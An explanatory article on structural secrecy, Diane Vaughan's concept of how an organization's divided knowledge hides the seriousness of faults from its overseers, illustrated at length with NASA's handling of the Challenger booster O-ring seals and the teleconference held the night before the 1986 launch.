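# Structural secrecy: how divided knowledge keeps organizations from seeing their own faults

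## How a fault can go unseen when nobody hides it

Structural secrecy, a concept from the sociology of organizations, is the way an organization's ordinary structure (its departments, ranks, sites and reporting rules) can keep the people with the power to correct a fault from seeing how serious it is, even though nobody intends to hide it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It is part of a larger literature on how things go wrong in organizations, which covers industrial accidents, intelligence failures and corporate misconduct.

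Studies in that literature repeatedly find that the warning facts were already inside the organization before the disaster. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) summarizes the work of the British sociologist Barry Turner, who analysed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years. Turner found that disasters develop over long "incubation periods", during which warning signals accumulate unnoticed. Often the information was available but was buried in irrelevant material, arrived only at the moment of crisis, or went to someone who responded passively or could not fit the pieces together.

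Two small examples come from the fire and explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Writing before the public inquiry had reported, Tombs (1990) notes in *Piper Alpha* that the operators on duty did not know a relief valve was missing from one of the pump systems, though they should have heard about it at the six o'clock shift handover. Workers had also told a foreman on board about gas leaks, but according to the operating company those reports never reached its staff onshore.

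Scattered information does not by itself show that the scattering caused a failure. Warnings were also scattered before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to several colleagues that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who had enrolled in flight training there and whom agents suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. But Choo attributes the failure mainly to a shared belief that any attack would come overseas, so someone who had both reports might still have discounted them.

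### Structural and individual secrecy

*System Effects*, Vaughan's chapter comparing the Challenger accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, defines structural secrecy as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". Information dependence is an overseer's reliance on the people under review for the facts and analysis used to judge them. Because the definition concerns a problem's seriousness, it covers cases where people throughout an organization know that a fault exists, as Vaughan says they did at NASA, but misjudge how dangerous it is.

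In individual secrecy, a person or group deliberately withholds information, as when a manager deletes a bad test result from a report. Suppose instead that the manager includes the result on page 30, but the executive, who receives forty such reports a week, never reads that far. The executive still doesn't know about the result, even though nobody withheld it.

Punishment can deter someone who knows of a danger and is tempted to stay quiet, but it has little effect on someone who has never seen the danger. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), argues that the law relies heavily on punishment because it treats managers as "amoral calculators" who weigh the gains of wrongdoing against the penalty. Vaughan cites, among other evidence, Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of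 costs and benefits in only two. This counts against the calculator as a general model, though it does not show that organizational structure explains the other 15 cases.

### Where structural secrecy comes from

Vaughan traces structural secrecy to features that all large organizations share. An imaginary railway company can illustrate them.

Division of labour determines who sees what. On a railway, for example, track crews log worn rails and the workshop logs damaged wheels. Neither log looks alarming on its own. Only someone who read both would notice that the damaged wheels come from trains that run over the worn rails.

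What each group does see then loses detail as it moves up the hierarchy. A crew spends ten minutes describing the worn rail to its supervisor, who gives the district manager one sentence about it, and the manager has five minutes at a monthly meeting to cover all maintenance. If each of four people in such a chain passes on half of the relevant detail, one sixteenth reaches the top. This is information filtering, the loss or change of content when people summarize, translate or select information for someone else, and it can happen even when everyone in the chain is honest and competent.

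Physical and social distance add to the loss of information. The director has never walked that stretch of line. A track worker who would mention an odd noise to a supervisor over tea would not telephone head office about it. Vaughan points out that the ignorance is mutual, since the worker doesn't know what the director is about to decide and so can't tell that the noise is relevant.

People may receive a complete message and still not understand it, sometimes because it uses specialist language. A metallurgist calls a crack "subcritical", meaning that it is still shorter than the length at which the rail would suddenly break. A finance director takes the word to mean "unimportant", though the crack may be growing. Changes in technology also make messages harder to understand for people who were once experts. An engineer who learned the trade on mechanical signals now approves signals that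 run on software, and has to catch up while doing a full-time job.

Vaughan observes that trying to solve this problem by sending everyone more information can leave people knowing less. After a near miss, the railway orders that every defect report go to every department. People now receive hundreds of pages each and leave most of them unread, which is known as information overload. The company responds with a one-page summary, which correctly states that 98 per cent of track inspections found no defect but omits that all the failures came from one junction.

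Outside reviewers can miss the same faults because they rely on the organization for information, a problem called information dependence. A safety inspector who works from the railway's own measurements can check the arithmetic and ask hostile questions, but can't find a crack that nobody measured. Giving the inspector a separate budget and boss removes some of the pressure to be lenient, but the inspector will have no new measurements unless some of the budget pays for them.

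### Ten small anomalies

A sensible reporting rule can leave a large problem unreported. For example, each of an organization's ten units might see an anomaly of strength 1 when the rule is to report anything above 3. Every unit follows the rule, so nobody reports anything, although the anomalies add up to 10. If each anomaly had a strength of exactly 3, the total would be 30 and still nobody would report anything.

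The example depends on four assumptions. The anomalies must have a common cause or do harm together, because otherwise it makes no sense to add them, just as ten unrelated scratches on ten machines don't add up to a larger fault. The total must matter to the organization, so that a combined 10 would have called for action. Each unit must see only its own anomaly. And no one can be collecting observations below the threshold, whether through a database or informal conversation. If any of these assumptions fails, either the danger goes away or someone notices it.

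The rule is strict because small readings are usually meaningless. Suppose that each unit's reading varies independently around zero, following the usual bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1, and that a fault raises the average reading in every unit to 1. Each unit's reading will then exceed 3 only about 2 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten units reports is about 21 per cent.

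Suppose someone adds up the ten readings. With the fault present, the total averages 10, while its chance variation grows only with the square root of ten, to about 3.2. A test again set at three standard deviations has a threshold of about 9.5 and detects the fault about 56 per cent of the time. When there is no fault, it raises a false alarm about 0.13 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for ten units that test separately.

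Lowering each unit's threshold is a poor substitute for pooling, which means bringing separately held facts together so that someone can judge them as a whole. With a threshold of 1, about 16 per cent of fault-free readings would trigger a report, so an organization with a thousand units would receive about 160 false reports in every round and be overloaded again.

Evidence of a fault can also be spread over time, and one group may see every piece but judge each on its own. Vaughan found that engineers treated damage to the shuttle's boosters this way, as a series of separate, local incidents. Psychologists study a related difficulty in small groups using "hidden profiles", tasks in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone.

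### Origins of the idea

In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) dates the study of systemic failure in organizations from Turner's book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). The idea that organizations act on partial knowledge is older. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon described decision-making as "boundedly rational": people know only some of the alternatives, can process only so much information, and work to deadlines, so they "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Dividing a large task makes it manageable for people with limited attention, but it also ensures that each person attends to only part of it.

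In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), a book on how organizations gather and use information, the sociologist Harold Wilensky argued that the main sources of distortion are hierarchy, specialization and centralization. He doubted that any reform could remove them. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence* (2010), a blog post on the book, lists his reasons: mastering a task takes specialists, controlling staff takes a hierarchy, and coordinating them takes a centre. American intelligence was one of his cases. Warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor had been scattered, and many officials concluded that the country needed a central agency to interpret them. Two decades later the country had such an agency, and a unified central judgment helped lead the government into the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Pooling intelligence had created a new danger, because an agreed estimate can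 conceal how much the experts disagree.

Wilensky's account is broader than Vaughan's and gives weight to motive. Subordinates, he noted, have an obvious reason to make information look better when their superiors will use it to evaluate them, and some of this is individual secrecy. But he also warned, in a passage Vaughan quotes, against critics who "see diabolical plots where there is only drift".

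Turner put the distribution of knowledge at the centre. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, among them rigid beliefs and the neglect of complaints from outside. His 1978 book sorted the information that could have prevented a disaster into four kinds, which Tombs sets out:

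- information that nobody had;
- information that people had but did not fully appreciate;
- information that someone had, but that nobody brought together with other information in time to see what it meant;
- information that was there to be had, but that had no place in the prevailing way of thinking.

Structural secrecy operates most plainly in Turner's third kind, fragmented knowledge. But this kind also includes facts that someone "wilfully withheld", so a fact that never reached the right person may have been lost through the organization's structure or kept back on purpose. Tombs makes this point against overly innocent readings of Piper Alpha. He argues that managers in the offshore industry considered workers and their unions untrustworthy sources, and that warnings failed partly for that reason. On this view, a structure that loses information may also suit the people in charge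 of it.

Turner saw that the pieces are often held by different organizations as well as different departments. He called this a "variable disjunction of information," meaning that several parties deal with one problem and none can obtain the same information about it as the others. Management Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, an article by Turner's widow, quotes his view that this condition is likely where a problem has vague goals and no established routine for solving it. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, reproduces a passage in which Vaughan credits him with asking how knowledge was distributed in an organization before an accident. She wrote that she added to his work by identifying the structural factors that distributed it that way.

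Vaughan had already examined this problem in a 1983 book on corporate misconduct. Vaughan cites that book, along with two earlier works by others, for the point that specialization can leave employees unaware that they are taking part in a violation. Suppose a sales office promises a delivery date, a factory substitutes an equivalent part to meet it, and a clerk copies the original specification onto the certificate. Each step is routine, but the customer receives a false certificate, and perhaps none of the three could tell.

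### How this differs from a "normal accident"

Structural secrecy is easy to confuse with the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. Such a system must be both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small independent failures can combine in ways operators cannot foresee or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that the trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Choo gives nuclear and chemical plants as examples and contrasts them with a large university, which has many complex interactions but seldom collapses during a strike, because staff can reschedule classes.

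In a normal accident, nobody knew the crucial fact that these particular failures would combine in this way. That fact belongs to the first of Turner's four kinds, and a meeting of everyone involved would probably not have revealed it. Structural secrecy concerns evidence that people did have, often for years. It requires neither complex technology nor speed, and can involve something as simple as a cracked rail. Better pooling of information is therefore a plausible remedy for structural secrecy, while Perrow's theory points towards simpler or more loosely coupled systems.

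Disasters can involve both, and the line between them is not sharp. The second edition of Turner's book, which the psychologist Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, argues that complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and may not be independent of each other. Perrow himself, in a later remark that *Barry Turner* quotes, expected only a few disasters to be true system accidents. He attributed the vast majority to organizational and, ultimately, sociocultural causes.

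## NASA's reviews of the Challenger booster seals, 1977 to 1985

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel rocket boosters. Engineers had known for more than eight years that this joint did not behave as its designers expected. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had discussed the joint before many of the 24 earlier flights and had decided each time to launch.

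### The joint and its two seals

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described how the booster joints were supposed to work. Each booster's fuel came in four steel cases, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint", the rim of the upper case slid into a groove on the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings ran round the joint to seal the gap between the metal surfaces, and putty on the fuel side shielded them from heat. At ignition, gas pressure would push the putty outwards, compressing the air behind it and pressing the first, or primary, O-ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the joint in the same way.

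Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. Inspectors later found that gas had partly burned some rings away, damage known as erosion, which the design did not allow for. Sometimes a thin jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and cut into a ring that had already sealed. In the more dangerous kind of erosion, blow-by, gas rushed past a ring that had not yet sealed and burned it on the way. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described blow-by as a race between the ring's sealing and its burning away.

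### From the first tests to the 1983 waiver

In 1977 Thiokol filled a test case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint. Instead the metal surfaces bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres), an effect engineers call joint rotation. Thiokol's engineers doubted that it would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it.

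Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, drew the opposite conclusion. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, Ray warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In February 1979 Ray visited two seal manufacturers, one of which told him that the gap was larger than any in its experience. No record shows that anyone told Thiokol about that either.

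Some knowledge was therefore divided from the start, but this explains only a little. Thiokol had the test measurements and was arguing with Marshall about what they meant. In August 1985 they still disagreed about how far the joint opened, and the "referee" test meant to settle this was unfinished at Challenger's last launch.

In November 1980 NASA placed the joint in criticality category 1R. The 1 meant that total failure of the joint could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and the R meant that the joint had a backup. Yet the same entry noted that nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. A year later, after the second shuttle flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. This was the first erosion found after a flight, and the deepest ever found in a field joint on a recovered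 booster. Nobody raised the erosion at the headquarters review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring did not work reliably after the joint rotated. On 17 December they moved the joint to category 1, for parts with no dependable backup. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the joint needed a waiver. A headquarters official signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

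The change of category had little effect on what people believed. Managers testified that they took it to mean the secondary ring would fail only when the sizes of the parts happened to combine badly. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R on their problem reports, and the Presidential Commission found the joint still listed as 1R at Marshall five weeks after the accident.

### The damage of 1984 and 1985

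Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a damaged field joint, but from the tenth, in February 1984, more than half did. The increase was probably due in part to a change in how the joints were tested for leaks. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between its two sealing rings, and NASA had raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch because putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. In a similar joint at the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88 per cent as the pressure was raised. Engineers at NASA and its contractor knew that the test made holes, but kept the higher pressure to make sure that each ring could seal.

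Thiokol justified further flights by calculating that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. NASA headquarters accepted this reasoning in March 1984, and later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared continuing to fly to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight.

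On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off in the coldest launch until then, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them. For the first time, heat also reached a secondary ring. Thiokol then ran bench tests in which a plate pressed on a ring and then moved away about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plate. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that in flight the secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing after the first third of a second.

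In June 1985 inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from a flight in April. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice Thiokol's supposed maximum, and gas had also eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem should stop launches until someone resolves it or shows that it will not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. Mulloy told the Commission that he took the constraint to mean the problem had to be discussed at every review, and that the stronger leak check would reveal any ring that could not seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why anyone still trusted the erosion calculation for the field joints when the one for the nozzle joint had just failed.

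By now several engineers at Thiokol were alarmed. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to the vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a task force, but in October R. V. Ebeling, who managed the ignition system, began a report on the task force's progress with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but he later told the Commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

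### How Vaughan studied these decisions

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she began the research expecting a case of misconduct, because the Commission had reported that managers broke NASA's rules. In the thirteenth month she checked the three most controversial incidents against NASA's written procedures and concluded that the managers had followed them. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985, using documents from before the accident to work out how people at the time understood what they were doing. She calls this method historical ethnography.

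The Commission had collected the boosters' paperwork, and the National Archives had opened it to the public. Vaughan described this collection in 1998 as more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, but in 2004 as over 122,000 pages of NASA documents. The figures are hard to reconcile, unless the later one leaves out the contractor's papers. She also used about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the people interviewed never testified before the Commission. She used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She also interviewed engineers, managers, safety regulators and others, many of them so often that she could not give a total number of interviews.

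Documents written before the accident are better evidence of what people believed at the time than later memories are. But the archive covers only the seals, which failed, so it cannot show how often NASA reasoned the same way about parts that never caused an accident.

Her finding about the rules is also open to dispute. The Presidential Commission cited a paragraph that required project offices to report any launch constraint to the managers above Marshall, and found that nobody did so. However, it also found that NASA's reporting requirements were scattered across many documents, with little agreement about which of them applied.

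### Why the booster engineers accepted the damage

Vaughan's explanation has three parts: a belief that developed among the people working on the boosters, a "culture of production" across NASA, and structural secrecy, which kept outsiders from correcting the belief.

Before each launch, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters, whom Vaughan calls the work group, had to judge every component an "Acceptable Risk". When damage appeared, they treated it as a new danger and analysed it. They found a local cause, such as a hole in the putty, concluded that the O-ring could tolerate the damage, and recommended flying. Their analysis then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to define unexpected results as acceptable because they have analysed each one and no disaster has followed.

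NASA's engineers didn't think they were lowering a standard. The shuttle was a new design meant to be reused, so they expected every flight to return with something to repair. In the early years undamaged flights often followed damaged ones, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. By 1985 engineers no longer had that reassurance, because eight of the year's nine flights had damage or signs of heat in the nozzle joints. Vaughan argues that the frequent damage then became reassuring in itself, because it kept returning in the predicted form and seemed to confirm that engineers understood it. Her argument fits the field joints better than the nozzle joint that failed in April 1985, where the damage far exceeded the prediction and the booster managers called it new and serious.

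Vaughan uses the term "culture of production" for three demands on everyone at NASA: to meet the standards of technical rigour set during the Apollo moon programme, to keep to cost and schedule, and to follow a growing body of rules. The concern with cost dated from the 1970s, when NASA won Congress's support by presenting the shuttle as a "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. In Vaughan's account, the three demands worked together. Test results convinced the work group that the seals held, although nobody fully understood why, and the schedule discouraged a long halt to find out. Because the group had followed every procedure, its members felt they had done what safety required.

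*Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), by the House Committee on Science and Technology, found that NASA had put schedules and cost ahead of flight safety in dealing with the joint, and that the drive towards 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches. The committee accepted that Congress shared the blame. Vaughan argues instead that the pressure influenced what people noticed and took for granted, so they did not experience it as a choice against safety. In support of her account, NASA did stop flying for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, when engineers considered them a clear threat. Schedule pressure therefore seems to have mattered most where the engineering evidence was ambiguous.

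### The Flight Readiness Review

None of this explains why nobody outside the work group stepped in. NASA had a procedure designed for such intervention, the Flight Readiness Review, which examined each shuttle at four levels before launch.

1. Thiokol's engineers presented their analysis to the manager of the rocket motor at Marshall.
2. The motor manager presented it to Mulloy, and Mulloy presented it to Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office. Together these reviews made up Level III and produced a single Marshall position.
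3. Marshall reported to Level II, the managers of the whole shuttle programme at the Johnson Space Center in Houston.
4. Level I, at NASA headquarters in Washington, gave the final approval under the associate administrator for space flight.

The House Committee on Science and Technology counted eight levels of review for Challenger's rocket motor because some levels met more than once. The meetings were open and deliberately hostile. Engineers sent out their assessments in advance and defended them in person before people from outside the work group whose only job was to find flaws in the analysis.

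According to Vaughan, the reviews were weak because reviewers could challenge only what the work group presented. For example, the calculation that erosion would stop at 0.090 inches assumed that the ring would seal, and testing that assumption required experiments that only the work group and its contractor were running. The reviewers became more confident in the design each time the group answered their criticism with more numbers.

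Reviewers also saw only part of the analysis. Under NASA's "delta review" rule, presenters covered only results that fell outside the hardware's expected performance. Once the work group had decided that some erosion was expected and acceptable, presenters no longer had to show further erosion of that size to the reviewers who might have questioned the decision. Nobody mentioned damage from an October 1985 flight at the headquarters review for the next flight.

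Problems that reached the upper levels usually came with a solution, because the rule required the responsible manager to explain a failure and say what would prevent it from happening again. In July 1985 Jesse Moore, the associate administrator, heard about the nozzle joint in which the primary ring had never sealed, and came away believing that a stronger leak check would minimize or eliminate erosion. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody told him that the stronger check probably made holes in the putty, or that all four nozzle joints already tested that way had eroded. The Commission concluded that Moore had been misled unintentionally.

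The concern about cold disappeared when a briefing was shortened. In February 1985, after the coldest launch until then, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, and Mulloy included this in an 18-page briefing to the Shuttle Projects Office. By the headquarters review on 21 February, the briefing had been cut to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. The chart also relied on "redundancy", more than two years after NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant.

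Sending headquarters all the information would not have solved the problem. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and a reviewer who spent one second on each without stopping would need almost two years. Vaughan reports that reviewers already received so much information that they relied on oral briefings. The House Committee on Science and Technology complained that NASA's internal communications mixed important matters with trivial ones. The committee concluded that the reviews had worked as well as their design allowed. In a passage Vaughan quotes, it added that the reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that project managers had already judged acceptable.

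It is harder to tell how much secrecy of any kind contributed to the failure, because the two official investigations disagreed. The Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the O-rings. The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that the information had reached every level of shuttle management, and blamed years of poor technical judgement. A meeting at NASA headquarters on 19 August 1985, where Thiokol and Marshall went through every known case of O-ring erosion, was strong evidence for the committee's view. Even the Presidential Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

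Both findings may be right, because the August briefing may not have reached everyone who approved the January launch. But the August meeting limits what structural secrecy can explain, because headquarters received the full general history of erosion, along with the project's conclusion that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters did not learn of the concern about cold or of the launch constraint. Vaughan's definition depends on seriousness, so it still covers this case, but only if headquarters could not reasonably have rejected the project's conclusion. The House committee thought headquarters should have rejected it.

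### Why the safety bodies did not step in

NASA also had safety staff to check the engineers' work. Milton Silveira, the chief engineer at headquarters, had overall responsibility for safety. Only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. Silveira told investigators that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a new design. That is easy to say after a disaster, but the remark suggests he never learned that Marshall had changed the joint's category to record the danger.

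At Marshall, the head of the reliability and quality office reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that the office's safety staff had to check. The office lost staff as the number of flights rose, but Vaughan puts more weight on its dependence on NASA for money, authority and evidence. It could not run its own tests, so it had no independent results to compare with the work group's.

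Someone could have combined the existing results without running new tests. By the end of 1985, field joints had shown damage or signs of heat on six flights, including the three coldest launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that those six would include all three would have been little more than 1 per cent. An analyst would also have needed to consider other explanations, such as the leak check, but Thiokol had already named cold as a factor in February 1985. The Presidential Commission found that hardly anyone had looked for trends. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality at Marshall, agreed that his staff had the figures and that the pattern would have been obvious if they had been properly assembled.

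Safety officials had helped to cut off the flow of reports. In March 1983, at the request of the safety director in Houston, NASA dropped the requirement that Marshall report most safety problems and trends to Level II. The director later said he had wanted to streamline the system for routine operations. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to the Level II managers. The only copy sent to Houston went to an engineer in the flight control division.

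The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, was outside NASA's chain of command. It had at most nine members and a staff of NASA employees, and its work ranged from tyres and brakes to management. The Presidential Commission found no sign that the panel had examined the booster joint. Vaughan notes that the panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals, and that safety staff heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious. The panel was therefore likely to miss dangers that the engineers had underestimated.

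A clerical error removed the last formal reminder of the joint's problems. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed that Marshall close the open reports on O-ring erosion, including the one that carried the launch constraint. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Presidential Commission that he did it "because I was asked to", since Marshall wanted old problems closed. Mulloy said he refused, but the staff who ran the tracking system entered the problem as closed anyway. A quality representative normally reminded managers of open problems at each Flight Readiness Review, but did not do so at Challenger's. The shuttle was cleared without any record of the constraint or of a waiver.

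## The Challenger teleconference and the dispute over Vaughan's explanation

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's last launch, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall to 22°F (−6°C) before dawn and to be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. The booster O-rings had never flown colder than 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait, but Thiokol's managers withdrew that advice before midnight. Many of those involved later testified in detail, so the evening is a good test of how much structural secrecy can explain.

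### The evening of 27 January

According to the Presidential Commission, at about 1 p.m. Eastern time NASA's rocket motor manager at Marshall asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold. Ebeling met with the engineers in Utah, who were adamant that the forecast temperatures were far outside their experience. He then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director of the motor project, who was at the Kennedy Space Center for the launch. McDonald passed on the latest forecast and asked that engineers, not programme managers, decide what to recommend.

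Marshall managers disagreed about Thiokol's message from the start. After the first call, at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions that the right people should look into.

Thiokol then had to prepare its case for a second call. Vaughan explains that the company itself chose the starting time, so that NASA could decide before crews began fuelling the shuttle at 12:30 a.m. and avoid the cost of draining the tank. The engineers divided the charts among themselves. Some wrote the final recommendation while others were still preparing the data, and the group faxed the charts to the other sites without discussing the full set. The call began at about 8:45 p.m. with 34 people: 14 in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Alabama and five at Kennedy in Florida. They had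 no video link, although NASA normally discussed launch decisions face to face.

Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the seals. Cold rubber is harder, and he compared pressing it into the joint to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The grease around the rings would also be thicker. Meanwhile the joint would keep opening, and if the primary ring sealed too late, the secondary ring might be unable to take over. He pointed to the jet-black grease that inspectors had found behind the primary rings after the cold launch of January 1985. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

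Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight in October 1985 that took off at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to distinguish the flights that leaked from those that did not. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but his only evidence was what he had seen when inspecting the hardware. Two bench tests had also shown a ring sealing at 30°F, though they did not use a real joint. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He told the Presidential Commission that NASA's existing rule set the minimum air temperature at 31°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

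Thiokol asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. McDonald testified to the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. With the telephone muted, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly went back to his photographs, until both saw they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

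Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a primary ring could still seal after losing three times as much material as in the worst case so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

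### Who did not know what

Vaughan argues that the separate sites and the mute button created structural secrecy in both directions. By the next morning, knowledge of the dispute was distributed as follows.

| People | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers in Utah | Several of them still opposed the launch | People at the other sites had expected NASA to cancel |
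| Hardy and his staff at Marshall | Thiokol had advised against launching, then in favour | The engineers in Utah still objected |
| Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy | The same, and that McDonald still wanted a delay | The engineers in Utah still objected |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had first wanted to wait for 53°F, and Thiokol now approved in writing | How widely the engineers opposed the launch |
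| The senior launch officials: Moore, Arnold Aldrich and Gene Thomas | Nothing about Thiokol's objections | That the teleconference had discussed stopping the launch |

McDonald's objections at Kennedy complicate Vaughan's account. During the private discussion and again after the call, he argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why NASA had flown the motor outside the conditions it was qualified for. So the two most important NASA managers at Kennedy knew that a senior Thiokol representative still objected, even if they knew nothing about the engineers in Utah. But Hardy, in Alabama, had heard McDonald ask Thiokol on the open line to consider that the secondary ring was in position to seal, and he took this as support for launching.

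The engineers in Utah had also heard Hardy say that he would not overrule Thiokol, so they knew that an unchanged recommendation would probably stop the launch. Knowing that people at Marshall were ready to cancel might have encouraged someone to speak up at 11 p.m., but the engineers did not need to know this to understand what was at stake in the private discussion.

Managers above Marshall did not know about the dispute because Marshall officials decided not to tell them. Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, and Lovingood had suggested warning him before the second call. Reinartz acknowledged that he chose not to. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas were driving back the booster recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the dispute belonged at his own level and that Thiokol and Marshall had settled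 it. Lucas heard about it at 5 a.m. but did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was outside that reporting line and believed that everyone now agreed.

Between 7 and 9 a.m., a crew that had not been on the call checked the launch pad for ice. Their infrared instrument showed about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that later failed. The reading would have interested Boisjoly, but the crew did not report it because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. This is a clear example of structural secrecy, because the information stayed with the crew even though they followed the rules.

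### The chart nobody made

During the teleconference, the managers compared temperatures only for flights whose field-joint O-rings had shown damage or signs of heat. There had been seven such flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, the latest on 12 January. On a chart of those seven flights alone, damage appears to happen in warm weather as well as cold.

Including the undamaged flights reveals a relation between temperature and O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission counted damage on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The probability that all the coldest flights would have damage by chance was about 1 in 90 at the end of 1985, and about 1 in 300 once the January flight was included. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis.

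The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later estimated the danger in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used data from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because the boosters from the other sank before anyone could inspect them. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data, showed how the probability of damage to a ring changed with temperature. They estimated that at 31°F the chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint was at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced that minimum to 2 per cent. The University of Waterloo uses the paper's introduction to teach students the dangers of judging a trend from part of the data.

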